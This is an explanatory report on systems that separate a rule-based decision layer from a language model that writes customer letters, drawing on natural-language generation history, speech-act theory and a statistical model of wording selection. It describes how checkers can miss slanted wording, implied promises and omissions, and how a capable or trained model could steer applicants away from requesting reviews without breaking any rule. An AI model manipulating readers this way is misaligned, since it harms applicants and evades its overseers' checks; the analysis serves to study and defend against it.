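# Separating what an AI decides from how it phrases things: does the split hold as models grow more capable?

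## The design that lets a model choose words but not decisions

Many AI systems that deal with the public have two parts. One part, usually a set of fixed rules or an ordinary program, makes the decision, such as whether a bank grants a loan or a shop refunds a customer. The other part, a language model, writes the message the customer reads. Engineers build systems this way to get the model's fluency without letting it decide the outcome. Whether this works, and whether it will keep working as models get better at writing and at predicting their readers, depends as much on how language and readers work as on software.

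A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next word of a text (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities*). It produces whole letters by predicting one word after another. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves and sounds, such as how warm or cautious its letters are. A frame is one of several ways of describing the same facts. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are equivalent frames for the same meat, meaning that they are true in exactly the same circumstances, but people sometimes respond to them differently.

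### From application to letter

Suppose an applicant asks a hypothetical lender for $12,000 and writes a few paragraphs about work, debts and a room let to a lodger. The system turns this message into four fields: income, debt payments, months in the current job and rent received. A decision function then maps the fields to a single outcome. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, defines such a function as one that always chooses the same action given the same exposed information and constraints, even if some of that information is noisy. The function can include more than rules. The credit system in *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision making* (2025) approves, rejects or refers each application using statistical scores, eligibility rules and profitability.

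The decision layer is the part of the system that selects the outcome. It outputs a decision record, a structured list of the outcome, the reasons and the facts used. For the invented applicant, the record might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Declined |
| Rules that fired (whose conditions the case met) | Debt payments above 40% of income; less than 12 months in current job |
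| Facts used | Debt payments are 46% of income; 7 months in current job |
| Missing facts | Proof of rental income, so rent not counted |
| Next step | Review on request within 30 days; 20% of last year's reviews changed the outcome |

The engineering account *Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations* includes a similar record, in which the outcome is to defer because nobody has verified an identity.

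The record then goes to the wording layer, the language model that turns the selected outcome into text for a reader. A checker compares the letter with the record before it is sent. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a checker for industrial monitoring, where detectors determine the cause of an abnormal sensor reading and a model only explains it. The explanation must follow the right format, name the cause the detectors determined, use only numbers found in the evidence, recommend a check that fits that cause, assert no other cause and stay within 80 words. If it breaks any of these six rules, a prewritten template replaces it.

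Let F be the facts, r the model's reply and T(F) the template. Let G(F, r) be 1 if the reply satisfies all six rules and 0 otherwise. The operator reads r when G(F, r) = 1 and T(F) otherwise. The template satisfies all six rules by construction, so every text that reaches the operator does too, however the model behaves.

That guarantee covers only what the rules can check. Klymenko's number rule tests whether a number appears in the evidence, but not whether the text uses it correctly. A lender's version would pass a letter telling the applicant "you have been in your job for 46 months" because 46 is in the record, even if it measures something else. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, describes a cruder failure, in which a check for the word "admitted" also accepts "not admitted". It also describes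 a stronger check. Another model, or the same one with a different prompt, sees only the finished letter and extracts its facts, and rules compare those facts with the ones the letter was meant to convey.

A model often interprets the user's input as well as phrasing the reply. According to Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic*, a guide to the company's Dialogflow CX software for chat agents, these agents always use language models to understand what a user wants, even when fixed flows control every reply. Rasa, a company whose software runs text and voice assistants, has a model turn each incoming message into commands, which predefined flows then carry out. The model can therefore end up making a decision either when it reads the input or when it writes the output. Suppose the lender counts only "regular" income, and a model reads the applicant's paragraphs and labels the lodger's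 rent irregular. The rules will then compute correctly from a judgement the model made, and nothing in the record will look wrong.

Engineers have partial remedies for this. Handschuh and colleagues make the model supply a verbatim quotation for each fact it extracts, and a rule accepts the fact only if the quotation occurs in the document. They concede that a plausible wrong value can still pass every such check. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that handles each output field according to whether its value already exists in the source. If it does, software copies the value and ignores anything the model offers in its place. If the field needs interpretation, the model still makes the judgement, but an identifier ties it to one entry in the original log so that an auditor can find it.

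### Templates, paraphrase and open conversation

Designs of this kind differ in how much language they leave to the model, and three strengths are worth keeping apart.

The strictest version of this design uses templates. A person writes "We declined your application because …" in advance, and the program inserts the reasons. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a phone-support conversation that a controller ran entirely on templates, without calling the model. The controller asked for the phone number, looked up the account, sent one check after another, and started a roaming procedure when the customer mentioned being in France. Handschuh and colleagues describe a slightly looser variant, in which the model writes the words before and after a gap without seeing the number that belongs there. The program fills the gap and rejects the wording if the model has written any digits itself.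 In the same design, the model can answer a question by picking numbered passages from a regulation, which the program then shows word for word. This prevents misquotation, but the model can still pick the wrong passage or leave out one that matters.

The middle strength is free paraphrase of a fixed record, where the model writes the letter but the outcome and reasons are already set. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one such letter, in which a language model explained a loan refusal from a standard credit dataset. The letter gave the applicant's estimated risk as 70% against a threshold of 25%, and named the 48-month term as the strongest factor. The paper scores it as fully faithful to the prediction and to the factors behind it. The letter also calls the requested term "dramatically longer" than the average among approved applicants, and introduces the applicant's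 credit history with "On a more positive note". The model chose this wording itself, and the faithfulness score does not measure it.

Developers can limit how much a model rewords a reply. Rasa's Contextual Response Rephraser, an optional tool that rewrites template replies, has a "temperature" setting from 0 to 2 that controls how much the wording may vary. The default is 0.3, and the documentation warns that higher settings are more likely to change the meaning.

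In open conversation, the loosest design, the model may say anything to the customer, but only the program can act. In an example from Handschuh and colleagues, if the model proposes a refund above an authority limit, a rule refuses it and returns the reason to the model, which must then propose something else. Amazon's cloud division added refund-processing agents to its customer-service product around the start of December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). This design can control payments as tightly as a template system does, but it has much less control over sentences, because most of what the model says in a long conversation doesn't correspond to any record.

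Systems described as having this design sometimes let the model make decisions too. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), a planner chooses whether to ask the user another question or commit to an answer, and the model puts that choice into words. But in some cases, such as when two or fewer candidates remain, the model itself picks the candidate. Anyone assessing such a system has to look for these exceptions one by one.

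### Why developers separate the two

The most practical reason is that a program gives the same answer every time it gets the same input. Flavio's *Don't let the LLM do the math* describes an app that recommends web-hosting services. Ordinary code computes every price and ranks the options, and the model writes only the commentary, so the developer can test that one questionnaire always yields the same recommendations at the same prices. The separation also helps locate faults. When a calendar assistant failed to get the information it needed, Sun could show that the decision to ask a question was right but the wording component had produced a question about the wrong thing.

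Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want a decision record. Commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets this as requiring the notice to be faithful to the decision model, since a creditor could otherwise give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. An auditor can check the notice against a decision record. arc42's *Grounded explainable loan decision*, a sample requirement for software architects, specifies that every reason for a refusal must map to an approved code. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, adds the benefit that business managers can own the decision logic while engineers look after the system around it.

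Developers also hope this design will reduce invented facts and sums. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluency makes an invented reason for a credit decision dangerous, because it persuades better than the correct one. In Flavio's app, the price display takes its figures from the code, so a made-up price cannot appear there. A customer may still read the wrong figure in the commentary and act on it, so Flavio seems too quick to conclude that such an error does not matter. Reducing errors also becomes a somewhat weaker reason for the design as models improve. Handschuh and colleagues found that a model alone was about as accurate as the combined system when there were few rules. They recommend the combined system when more than accuracy is required, such as an audit trail or a guarantee that a certain action will never happen.

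The most important long-run reason for this design comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Training might leave a model with aims that nobody wanted and that testing failed to reveal. Such a model would have more power to pursue those aims if it approved loans, and so directly controlled money, than if it only worded letters about decisions a program had already made. Handschuh and colleagues give the closest engineering version of this argument. In their design, every effect of a model's proposal must pass a rule that can refuse it, though they caution that such rules cover only the failures the rule writers foresaw.

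Unlike the argument from accuracy, this one still applies if the model calculates well, but it assumes that the model can't change much through wording alone. A letter that discourages an applicant from asking for a review leaves them in the same position as if the review had been refused.

### Fidelity, neutrality and completeness

Whether the split keeps the model from making decisions is too broad a question for one test, so this report divides it into the three below. These tests are the report's own way of sorting the evidence, and no regulator or engineering body has adopted them as a standard.

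A text has fidelity if a reader can recover the recorded decision and reasons from it, unaltered. This sentence meets that test: "We declined your application because your debt payments are 46% of your income, above our limit of 40%, and because you have been in your job for 7 months and we require 12." If it said only "We declined your application because your debt payments are above our limit," it would be true but would fail the test. An applicant who paid off the debts and reapplied the next week would be refused again for too little time in the job. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives a similar case based on US public-housing rules. A family had assets over the limit and also owned a suitable home, each of which barred admission, but a model's explanation mentioned only the assets. That explanation fails the definition used here, though Arunkumar V counts it as faithful,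 using "fidelity" for the weaker property of naming one true reason.

A set of permitted wordings is neutral if readers make the same later choices, such as whether to request a review, reapply or borrow elsewhere, whichever wording they read. Only observing readers can show this. "You can ask for a review within 30 days" and "Within 30 days, you can ask for a review" are neutral if equally many applicants ask for a review after reading each. "Four reviews in five leave the decision unchanged" and "One review in five changes the decision" are not neutral if fewer applicants ask after reading the first. A fidelity checker has no reason to reject either of these last two statements, because both match the record. Rasa's documentation for its rephraser acknowledges that users will often behave differently even though the assistant's own behaviour stays the same. The law on credit notices allows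 for such differences. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes official commentary that allows a lender to write "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence".

The record is complete if it contains every promise, recommendation and judgement that the text makes. "We had no proof of your rental income, so we did not count it" passes this check, but "Send us proof of your rental income and we will approve the loan" fails because the record contains no such promise. It would fail even if the promise were true. In this case the promise is also false, because proof of rental income would not resolve the problem of the applicant's seven months in the job.

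A sentence of this kind has already cost a company money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out requests after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, most of the refund the chatbot had described. Air Canada did not disclose what kind of chatbot it was, so the case cannot be counted as a language model's failure.

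## Whether language allows content and wording to be chosen separately

A lender that makes a decision and then has a model phrase it assumes that the content of a text can be settled before its wording is chosen. The assumption predates language models. From the 1970s on, engineers wrote programs that turned structured data into English, and most of these programs had one component to select and arrange the information and another to put it into sentences. Researchers called the two jobs "what to say" and "how to say it", and some came to think that a program could not finish the first without starting the second.

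### One shooting, thirty-six versions

Danlos (1984), in *Conceptual and Linguistic Decisions in Generation*, argued against choosing content and wording separately, using the example of a record in which John shoots Mary in the head and she dies as a result. In the design she attacked, such a record passes through a series of modules. The first module, which contains no knowledge of any particular language, determines the order of the information and what to leave implicit. The next one selects the words, and the last ones build the sentences.

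If the first module puts the death before the shooting, the result is something like "Mary is dead because John shot her in the head." A better version in English is "Mary was killed by John. He shot her in the head," because the verb "kill" expresses both the death and the fact that somebody caused it. But a module that orders the death and its cause as two separate items cannot allow for a verb that combines them unless it has information about English verbs.

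Danlos then took the verbs "kill" and "shoot" as given and counted the ways of combining them. Either the death or the shooting can come first (2 options), and the text can be one sentence or two (2 more). Each verb can be active, passive with the culprit named, or passive without the culprit (3 × 3). Only 15 of the resulting 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 combinations give acceptable text. "Mary was killed by John. She was shot" is fine, but "Mary was shot. She was killed by John" is awkward. The shooting can still come first in other combinations, such as "Mary was shot by John. She was killed." Modules that made these choices independently and at random would produce awkward text more than half the time. Danlos thought that no general rule of meaning explained which combinations work, so a program would have to store the list of 15.

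The choice of verb also restricts the order of the sentences. "Assassinate" and "murder" cannot normally follow a description of the act, so "John shot the Pope in the head. He assassinated him" sounds wrong. This causes no difficulty for a famous victim, because Danlos judged that such a text should give the death first anyway. For an ordinary victim, she preferred "murder" but also preferred to give the shooting first, and the two preferences conflict. The program must either reverse the order ("John murdered Mary. He shot her in the head") or use a weaker verb ("John shot Mary in the head. He killed her"). Danlos had only intuitions about which preference to give up, and the right priority seemed to vary from case to case. She concluded that a text generator must not consist of modules that make these decisions in a fixed order.

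Most of this is harmless to a system that makes decisions about people. Danlos's asterisks mark text that is awkward but not necessarily ungrammatical or hard to interpret, and nearly all her versions, good and bad, report the same killer, victim and death. Similarly, a clumsily worded refusal letter still conveys the same decision. Danlos also limited her argument to "how to say it" and left "what to say" aside.

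Two of her examples are stronger evidence against choosing content and wording separately. One, in a footnote, is the awkward sentence "Mary was killed by being shot by John." Deleting "by John" improves the style, but readers can then no longer tell who killed Mary, so the stylistic edit causes a small loss of fidelity.

The other is the word "murder". According to Blumenstyk and McKeown's *Monitoring Conceptual and Linguistic Decisions to Generate Coherent Text*, "kill" means causing a death, "murder" means doing so intentionally, and "assassinate" means intentionally killing someone famous. Danlos's record has the heading "crime" but no entry for what John intended, so a program that writes "murdered" adds a judgement, and the text fails the completeness test. Worse, in her example the judgement depends on the order of the sentences. The program writes that John "killed" Mary if it tells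 the story chronologically, but that he "murdered" her if it starts with the death.

The writer of a loan letter has the same kind of choice. Suppose the record lists proof of rental income as missing. "We had no proof of your rental income" reports this. "You failed to prove your rental income" also implies that the applicant was at fault, and "you were unable to prove your rental income" suggests that the income may not exist.

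### PAULINE's accounts of a protest

In Danlos's examples a judgement enters the text by accident, whereas PAULINE, a program Eduard Hovy built at Yale, added judgements on purpose. In April 1986 students built a shantytown on a Yale plaza to press the university to sell its holdings in companies doing business in South Africa. Officials pulled it down, police arrested 76 people, and Yale later let the students rebuild. *Generating Natural Language Under Pragmatic Constraints* (Hovy, 1987) represents these events as a network of about 120 elements, from which PAULINE produced more than 100 different texts. The facts stayed the same, and the user changed only settings such as the speaker's sympathies, the hearer's mood and the time available. Hoeppner (1990), reviewing the book based on Hovy's thesis, counted 23 such settings, each with three possible values.

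When its sympathies were set to the protesters, PAULINE wrote that "a large number of concerned students" had put up the shantytown. In the official Yale version, "a small number of students" had put it up, and officials "had to disassemble" it. Several kinds of choice produced the difference.

The simplest choice was among near-synonyms. Hovy's *Two Types of Planning in Language Generation* explains how the program chose the phrase "a large number". One routine collected expressions of quantity, such as "a few", "many" and "a number", and their connotations. The program's goal of favouring the students narrowed the options to "many" and "a large number", and it chose the second because it also had the goal of sounding formal. Verbs differed in the same way. In the protesters' version, Yale "told" the students to build elsewhere and officials "destroyed" the shantytown, while in the official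 version Yale "requested" that they move.

PAULINE also selected different facts for each version. Only the protesters' version reports the arrests and the local community's support, and only the official version reports that the students refused to leave. In an extreme case from another domain, the user had PAULINE play a Jimmy Carter supporter telling an irascible boss, who supported Kennedy, about a primary that Carter had lost. The program found nothing that both of them would like to hear, so it produced no text.

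Finally, PAULINE added conclusions that were not in its original input. In a conference paper on this part of the program, Hovy marked four in a text PAULINE generated against the protesters: the students had a "confrontation" with Yale, they "took over" the plaza, they acted "in order to force" the university to sell, and Yale was "being conciliatory".

A checker could catch some of this by comparing the text with the record. It could reject "being conciliatory" because nothing in the record supports it (the completeness test), or flag the missing arrests (a matter of fidelity). It would have much more trouble with "told" and "requested", or with "large" and "small", if the record held only a number or a bare instruction to move. These choices threaten neutrality. Hovy observed that in real accounts of the protest, the writer's opinion builds up from many small clues rather than from any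 single item. A checker that judges each sentence separately can therefore pass a slanted letter. Even the version Hovy presents as neutral uses the same verb as the protesters' version, saying that officials "destroyed" the shantytown.

When PAULINE interpreted an event as a confrontation, it also added that interpretation to its own record for later use. Hovy defended this by arguing that people often understand a topic better after explaining it. For a lender this would be a serious mistake, because if the wording layer can write "applicant uncooperative" into the record, the next letter can repeat the phrase and pass the completeness test. The test is useful only if the wording layer cannot change the record.

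PAULINE is limited evidence. It slanted its texts because a user told it to, so it shows how much room a fixed set of facts leaves for slant, but not what a wording layer will do when nobody asks for one. Hoeppner complained that Hovy never states precisely what the input looked like, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which other phrases went beyond it. The program also could not measure its effect on readers, and Hovy conceded that it assumed, "perhaps naively", that they would react as expected.

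Hovy's conclusion was close to Danlos's. A speaker who wants to seem friendly or to favour one side cannot plan this in advance as a series of steps, because the effect comes from "an extra adjective here, a slanted verb there", and those options appear only as the sentence takes shape. Hovy therefore had PAULINE alternate between planning and wording. This is a problem for a design that keeps decisions away from a language model but lets it choose the wording, since much of the slant comes from the wording.

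### Why most builders kept the two apart

Blumenstyk and McKeown replied to Danlos that her awkward cases follow from general principles. They argued that a more specific verb supports more inferences, so it marks its sentence as the main point, which should come first. That explains why "assassinated" sounds wrong after "shot", and the rule also applies to other subjects. "I raced to work yesterday. I left a little late" is fine, but the reverse order is odd. With the plainer verb "drove", either order works. Their evidence is a handful of sentences judged by ear, and they accept that context can override the rule. Still, it seems a better explanation than a list of 15 patterns.

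They built the principle into a program called GEN, which kept separate modules but allowed decisions to be withdrawn. Given a record in which Mary shoots John Kennedy and he dies, the planner assumed by default that the two events mattered equally, and put the shooting before the death. The word-choice module then picked "assassinate", because the record marked Kennedy as famous. That verb made the death the main point, which conflicted with the assumption of equal weight. The planner withdrew that assumption because it had the weakest support, then changed the order to match the new emphasis, and the program produced "Mary assassinated John Kennedy. She shot him." The word choice changed only the emphasis and order of the two events in the plan. A lender could likewise let the model request a different order for the two reasons, but give it no way to change the outcome.

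But GEN did not solve the problem of added judgements. By Blumenstyk and McKeown's definition, "assassinate" implies intention as well as fame, yet the input they print records only a shooting and a death. The program did better in another of their examples, where it wrote that Donna "escaped" the house, rather than left it, only when the record included her fear. Tying each loaded word to a recorded fact is a good remedy in a program with a small, handwritten vocabulary, where an engineer can find and correct the faulty entry for "assassinate", but a language model has no such list of entries.

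Later system builders mostly kept the separation and worried less about the exceptions. *Integrating Text Planning and Linguistic Choice Without Abandoning Modularity* (Rubinoff, 2000) reports that Ehud Reiter described a one-way pipeline as the consensus design in 1994, and that he argued the interactions between content and wording were minor enough to ignore or patch one at a time. Rubinoff called it reckless to assume that problems would never appear, but the many working systems supported Reiter's view.

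Choosing content and wording separately was good enough for texts like weather reports. The record consists of temperatures, times and wind speeds, and a few standard phrases cover each of them. Nobody is to blame for rain, so the writer faces no choice like the one between "killed" and "murdered". The text makes no commitment to the reader, and a stiff sentence does little harm. The same is true of many stock summaries and equipment logs. A refusal letter contains similar numbers, but it also concerns a person's conduct, comes from a party with an interest in the matter, and affects what the reader does next.

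Even systems that separate content from wording sometimes let style decide content. Rubinoff describes how McKeown's earlier program TEXT, which answered questions about a database, left out the fact that something travels in or under water whenever including it would have required the ugly adjective "water-going". The omission never mattered in the sentences TEXT happened to produce, but a wording layer that did the same might leave out the second reason for a refusal because it made the sentence clumsy.

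Rubinoff's own program, IGEN, kept the components apart without ignoring such effects. Its language component proposed several wordings and labelled each one, noting any missing information, extra information and indirect suggestions. The planner used these labels to choose a wording, so it needed no knowledge of English. This comes close to running the fidelity and completeness tests on every candidate sentence. However, the method works only as well as the labelling, and a lender that had a language model label the model's own sentences would be trusting the model again.

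### Promises, refusals and apologies

The text generators treated sentences as a way to convey information. The philosopher J. L. Austin had already pointed out, in lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962), that many sentences perform actions instead. For example, a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet rather than describing one. Philosophers now call such actions speech acts. They depend on circumstances, so saying "Out" ends a batsman's innings only if the speaker is the umpire.

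A refusal is also a speech act. The entry "Declined" in the decision record settles what the lender will do, but the applicant hasn't been refused until a letter goes out under the lender's name. This doesn't by itself give the model any power, because the record determines which speech act the letter should perform. But the model may word the refusal badly or perform other speech acts as well. "Your application does not currently match our lending profile" could be a refusal, a request for more information or a comment on an unfinished case. The sentence fails on fidelity if a reader can't tell from it what the lender decided.

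Promises are the greater danger, mainly to completeness. Austin noted that "I shall be there" can be a promise without containing the word. If asked, the speaker may say it was a promise, or only an intention or a forecast. "We shall look at your application again when you have been in your job for a year" has the same ambiguity, and the invented lender's record contains no such commitment. A checker that searches for "promise" and "guarantee" would not flag it. Austin looked for a single feature of grammar or vocabulary that would identify all such sentences and found none.

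Austin's account suggests that a letter written by a language model can make a promise on the lender's behalf, even though the model has no authority to bind the lender and perhaps no intentions. He held that a person who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised, in bad faith, so the missing intention does not cancel the act. On authority, he noted that a signature connects a written text to whoever is acting through it, and the signature on the letter is the lender's. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

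Apologies raise a smaller version of the problem. Austin asked whether "I am sorry" is the same as "I apologise". "We are sorry to disappoint you" expresses regret, but "we apologise for declining your application" suggests that the lender did something wrong, which nothing in the record supports. The problem is greater in negotiation, because making an offer is itself a move in the negotiation.

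Austin distinguished three things a speaker does, which correspond roughly to the three tests. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain meaning, which the fidelity test checks. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning, promising or advising, and the completeness test checks whether the record authorised it. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as persuading or deterring someone, which the neutrality test covers. Knowing one of these acts does not establish the others. In Austin's example, the meaning of "It is going to charge" can be perfectly clear while it remains unclear whether the speaker is giving a warning. Similarly, "four reviews in five leave the decision unchanged" may be plain information or advice not to bother, and a checker cannot tell which by comparing the figure with the record.

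### What readers infer from what is left unsaid

A letter can also convey things that none of its sentences state. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called these implicatures. In his opening example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker never says that the friend is dishonest, but the listener assumes that the remark has a point and concludes that he may be.

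Grice's explanation is that people normally expect a speaker to be cooperative, which means giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more, having grounds for it, keeping to what is relevant, and putting it clearly. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for a further thought that would make sense of it. Consider "We cannot approve this at present." The applicant can reason as follows:

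1. "We cannot approve this" would have been enough to refuse the loan.
2. The lender added "at present", and presumably had a reason.
3. The words are relevant only if the answer might be different later.
4. So the lender probably expects to approve the loan later.

The record contains nothing of the kind, but the sentence is still true, and a checker that compares its stated content with the outcome "Declined" will accept it. Grice made the general point that what a speaker implies may be false even though what they say is true.

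The wording could fail all three tests here. The applicant may take the refusal for a postponement, which is a failure of fidelity. If the hint of a later yes counts as a promise, as it seems it should, the text is also incomplete. The wording is not neutral either, because an applicant who decides to wait may miss the 30-day limit for requesting a review or not try another lender. Grice also noted that an implicature is often indefinite, because several explanations would make sense of the same remark. A checker therefore cannot list every reading in advance. One reader may expect approval after a year in the job, another once the debts are lower, and a third when the lender has more money to lend.

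Grice's theory partly supports the separation. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, so a program could insert a fixed sentence such as "We cannot say whether a later application would succeed." More important, most implicatures depend on what is said rather than the particular words, so a paraphrase usually implies the same thing. Replacing "at present" with "for now" changes little. A program that fixed everything a letter says, including qualifiers like "at present", would therefore also fix most of what the letter implies. Many systems, however, allow much looser paraphrase.

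The exception is implicature that depends on manner. Grice imagined a reviewer who avoids the word "sang" and writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" closely matching the score. Any reader will gather that the performance was dreadful. A lender that writes "your application did not result in an approval" instead of "we declined your application" similarly invites readers to look for a reason for the roundabout wording. Readers may even infer something from which of two equivalent frames a writer chooses, which is the idea behind information leakage.

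Omissions can be just as suggestive. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising his English and his regular attendance, and says nothing else. The reader infers that he is no good at philosophy. Similarly, a loan letter that gives the outcome and both reasons but does not mention the review suggests that no review is available. The letter has fidelity as defined here, since the reader can recover the decision and the reasons, and it asserts nothing that is missing from the record. It violates only neutrality, because fewer applicants will ask for a review. The strictest form of the design makes this easy to fix, because the lender can have the program add a fixed sentence about the right to a review to every refusal, without letting the model control whether it appears.

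## Why a better writer could steer readers more, in theory

A sentence that every refusal letter must contain, such as one about the right to a review, can be worded in many ways. If some wordings lead more applicants to ask for a review, a writer that can identify those wordings can influence how many applicants ask without changing the decision. A small statistical model gives an idea of how large this effect could be and which parts of it grow with the writer's ability.

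### Picking the best-looking wording

Suppose the lender's program has refused a loan and permits k wordings of the letter. Each wording shifts the share of applicants who ask for a review by some number of percentage points, compared with the average permitted wording. The standard deviation of these shifts is s. If s = 2, about two in three wordings fall within 2 points of the average. A language model writes the letter. It predicts the shift for each wording and sends the one it predicts will best serve its purpose. The correlation r between the predicted and true shifts is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions.

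Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a wording's prediction lies above the average prediction. If predictions and shifts follow normal distributions (bell curves), a wording with prediction z has an expected true shift of r × s × z. The writer picks the highest z among k wordings. The expected value of that maximum, m(k), is 1.54 for 10 wordings, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Therefore:

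expected gain = r × s × m(k)

The table applies the formula with s = 2 points. All the inputs are invented, so the results are only an illustration.

| Accuracy of predictions (r) | Wordings to choose from (k) | Gain in points | People moved per million letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 | about 9,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 1.9 | about 19,000 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.5 | about 25,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 5.2 | about 52,000 |
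| 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | about 9,000 |

If 200,000 of a million refused applicants would normally ask for a review, the best writer in the table could cut that number to about 148,000, and every letter could still pass the fidelity test.

Greater capability raises r and the number of wordings a writer can consider, while the system's design controls s and how many wordings are allowed. Limiting the number of wordings helps only if the limit is severe. Halving it from 1,000 to 500 lowers m(k) only from 3.24 to 3.04, and the lender would have to allow only two wordings to hold the better writer to the weaker one's 0.9 points. Alternatively, the lender could reduce s from 2 points to less than 0.4, for instance by fixing the wording of the sentences that most affect the reader's next choice. A template allows one wording, so the writer gains nothing from selection, although the person who wrote the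 template may have slanted it.

The formula assumes that the wordings' effects are independent of one another, so it overstates the writer's gain when wordings are similar. In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) works out the mathematics of a related problem, in which a researcher tries many analyses of the same data and reports the most striking result. When candidates are similar, the gain depends on how many are distinguishable. If a thousand drafts fall into ten groups of near-copies, the writer in effect has ten wordings, and the gain drops from 5.2 points to 2.5. Even with independent candidates, the maximum grows only as the square root of 2 log k, so going from a thousand wordings to a million raises m(k) from 3.24 to about 4.9.

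Biau also shows that two independent searches through many candidates reach nearly the same value but almost never pick the same candidate. A lender that looked for one manipulative phrase might therefore find a different one in each batch of letters, with much the same effect on readers. Banning the top wording out of 1,000 would only lower the expected gain from 5.2 points to about 4.7.

The normal distribution matters too, because it allows a few wordings to have very large effects. If the shifts were instead spread evenly between two limits, with the same s of 2 points, no wording could move readers by more than 3.5 points, however many wordings the writer considered.

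### Plausible values for s and r

One measured spread comes from political advertising. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 randomised experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. After allowing for sampling noise, they estimated the standard deviation of the true effects on vote choice at 0.3 points for the 2020 presidential race and 0.5 for other 2020 races. For 2018 it was 1.4 points (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 1.5 in the article's text). With s = 0.3, the most skilled writer in the table would gain only 0.8 points.

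Votes are probably harder to influence than whether people return a form. The same article cites an analysis of 4,964 experiments on website design, in which effects had a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units, or about 2.2 points for something that half of visitors do. Neither figure applies directly to letters, because advertisements and web pages differ in content, images and layout as well as wording, whereas permitted wordings of one decision record share the same facts. An s of 2 points is therefore possible but may well be too high.

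People seem to have trouble achieving a high r. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues tested whether features such as tone, emotion and the choice of messenger predicted which advertisements worked, and found that features that helped in one election often failed in the next. Experience may not help much. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at forecasting the effects of 172 messages.

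Language models may do better. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. We cannot use that number directly in the formula, because it covers experiments on many subjects, and ranking paraphrases of a single letter is probably harder. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the published version of the study, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This would not hinder a writer that only needs to rank wordings, since halving every prediction does not change their order.

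The evidence for a low r is better where the outcome is something people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 climate interventions. The simulated answers matched individual people's answers almost as well as predictions from simple regression models did. But the language models' estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error, and were worst for environmental action. When the researchers reversed the persuasive force of three interventions, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

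Asking for a review is an action, so this is a serious objection to assuming r = 0.8. However, the models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The study is more useful for showing how to measure r, by comparing predicted and real changes in behaviour, than for estimating its present value.

### Selection without intention

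The formula does not require any intent to influence readers. Any procedure that scores wordings and keeps the highest-scoring one will produce the gain, where r is now the correlation between the score and the shift in readers' choices. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses a simple version called best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies, a scoring program rates them, and the system returns the top-rated one. The score is only a proxy for what the developer values, and the paper examines whether and at what point generating more replies starts to make the chosen one worse.

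Training can have the same effect. Suppose the lender post-trains its model on applicants' approval ratings, and applicants rate letters slightly higher when the refusal sounds final, because they are left with less to worry about. Those letters also discourage requests for review. If the correlation between the rating and the drop in review requests is only 0.2, and training selects as strongly as picking the best of 100 wordings, the formula gives a drop of 0.2 × 2 × 2.51 = 1.0 point, or about 10,000 fewer requests per million letters. This could happen without anyone at the lender wanting it or the model representing it as a goal.

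Training on sales would favour wordings that sell, and training on completed forms would favour wordings that make an optional form seem compulsory. Some developers favour persuasive wording on purpose, as in later persuasion trials where the models pick among candidate replies. When it happens by accident, it is harder to notice because the score has a harmless name, such as "completed forms".

Selection during training also weakens an apparent safeguard, in which a lender has the model write only one draft per letter so that it can't choose among several. If training has already compared many wordings and made the high-scoring ones more likely, the single draft will tend to carry the same slant.

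### Persuasion when the facts are fixed

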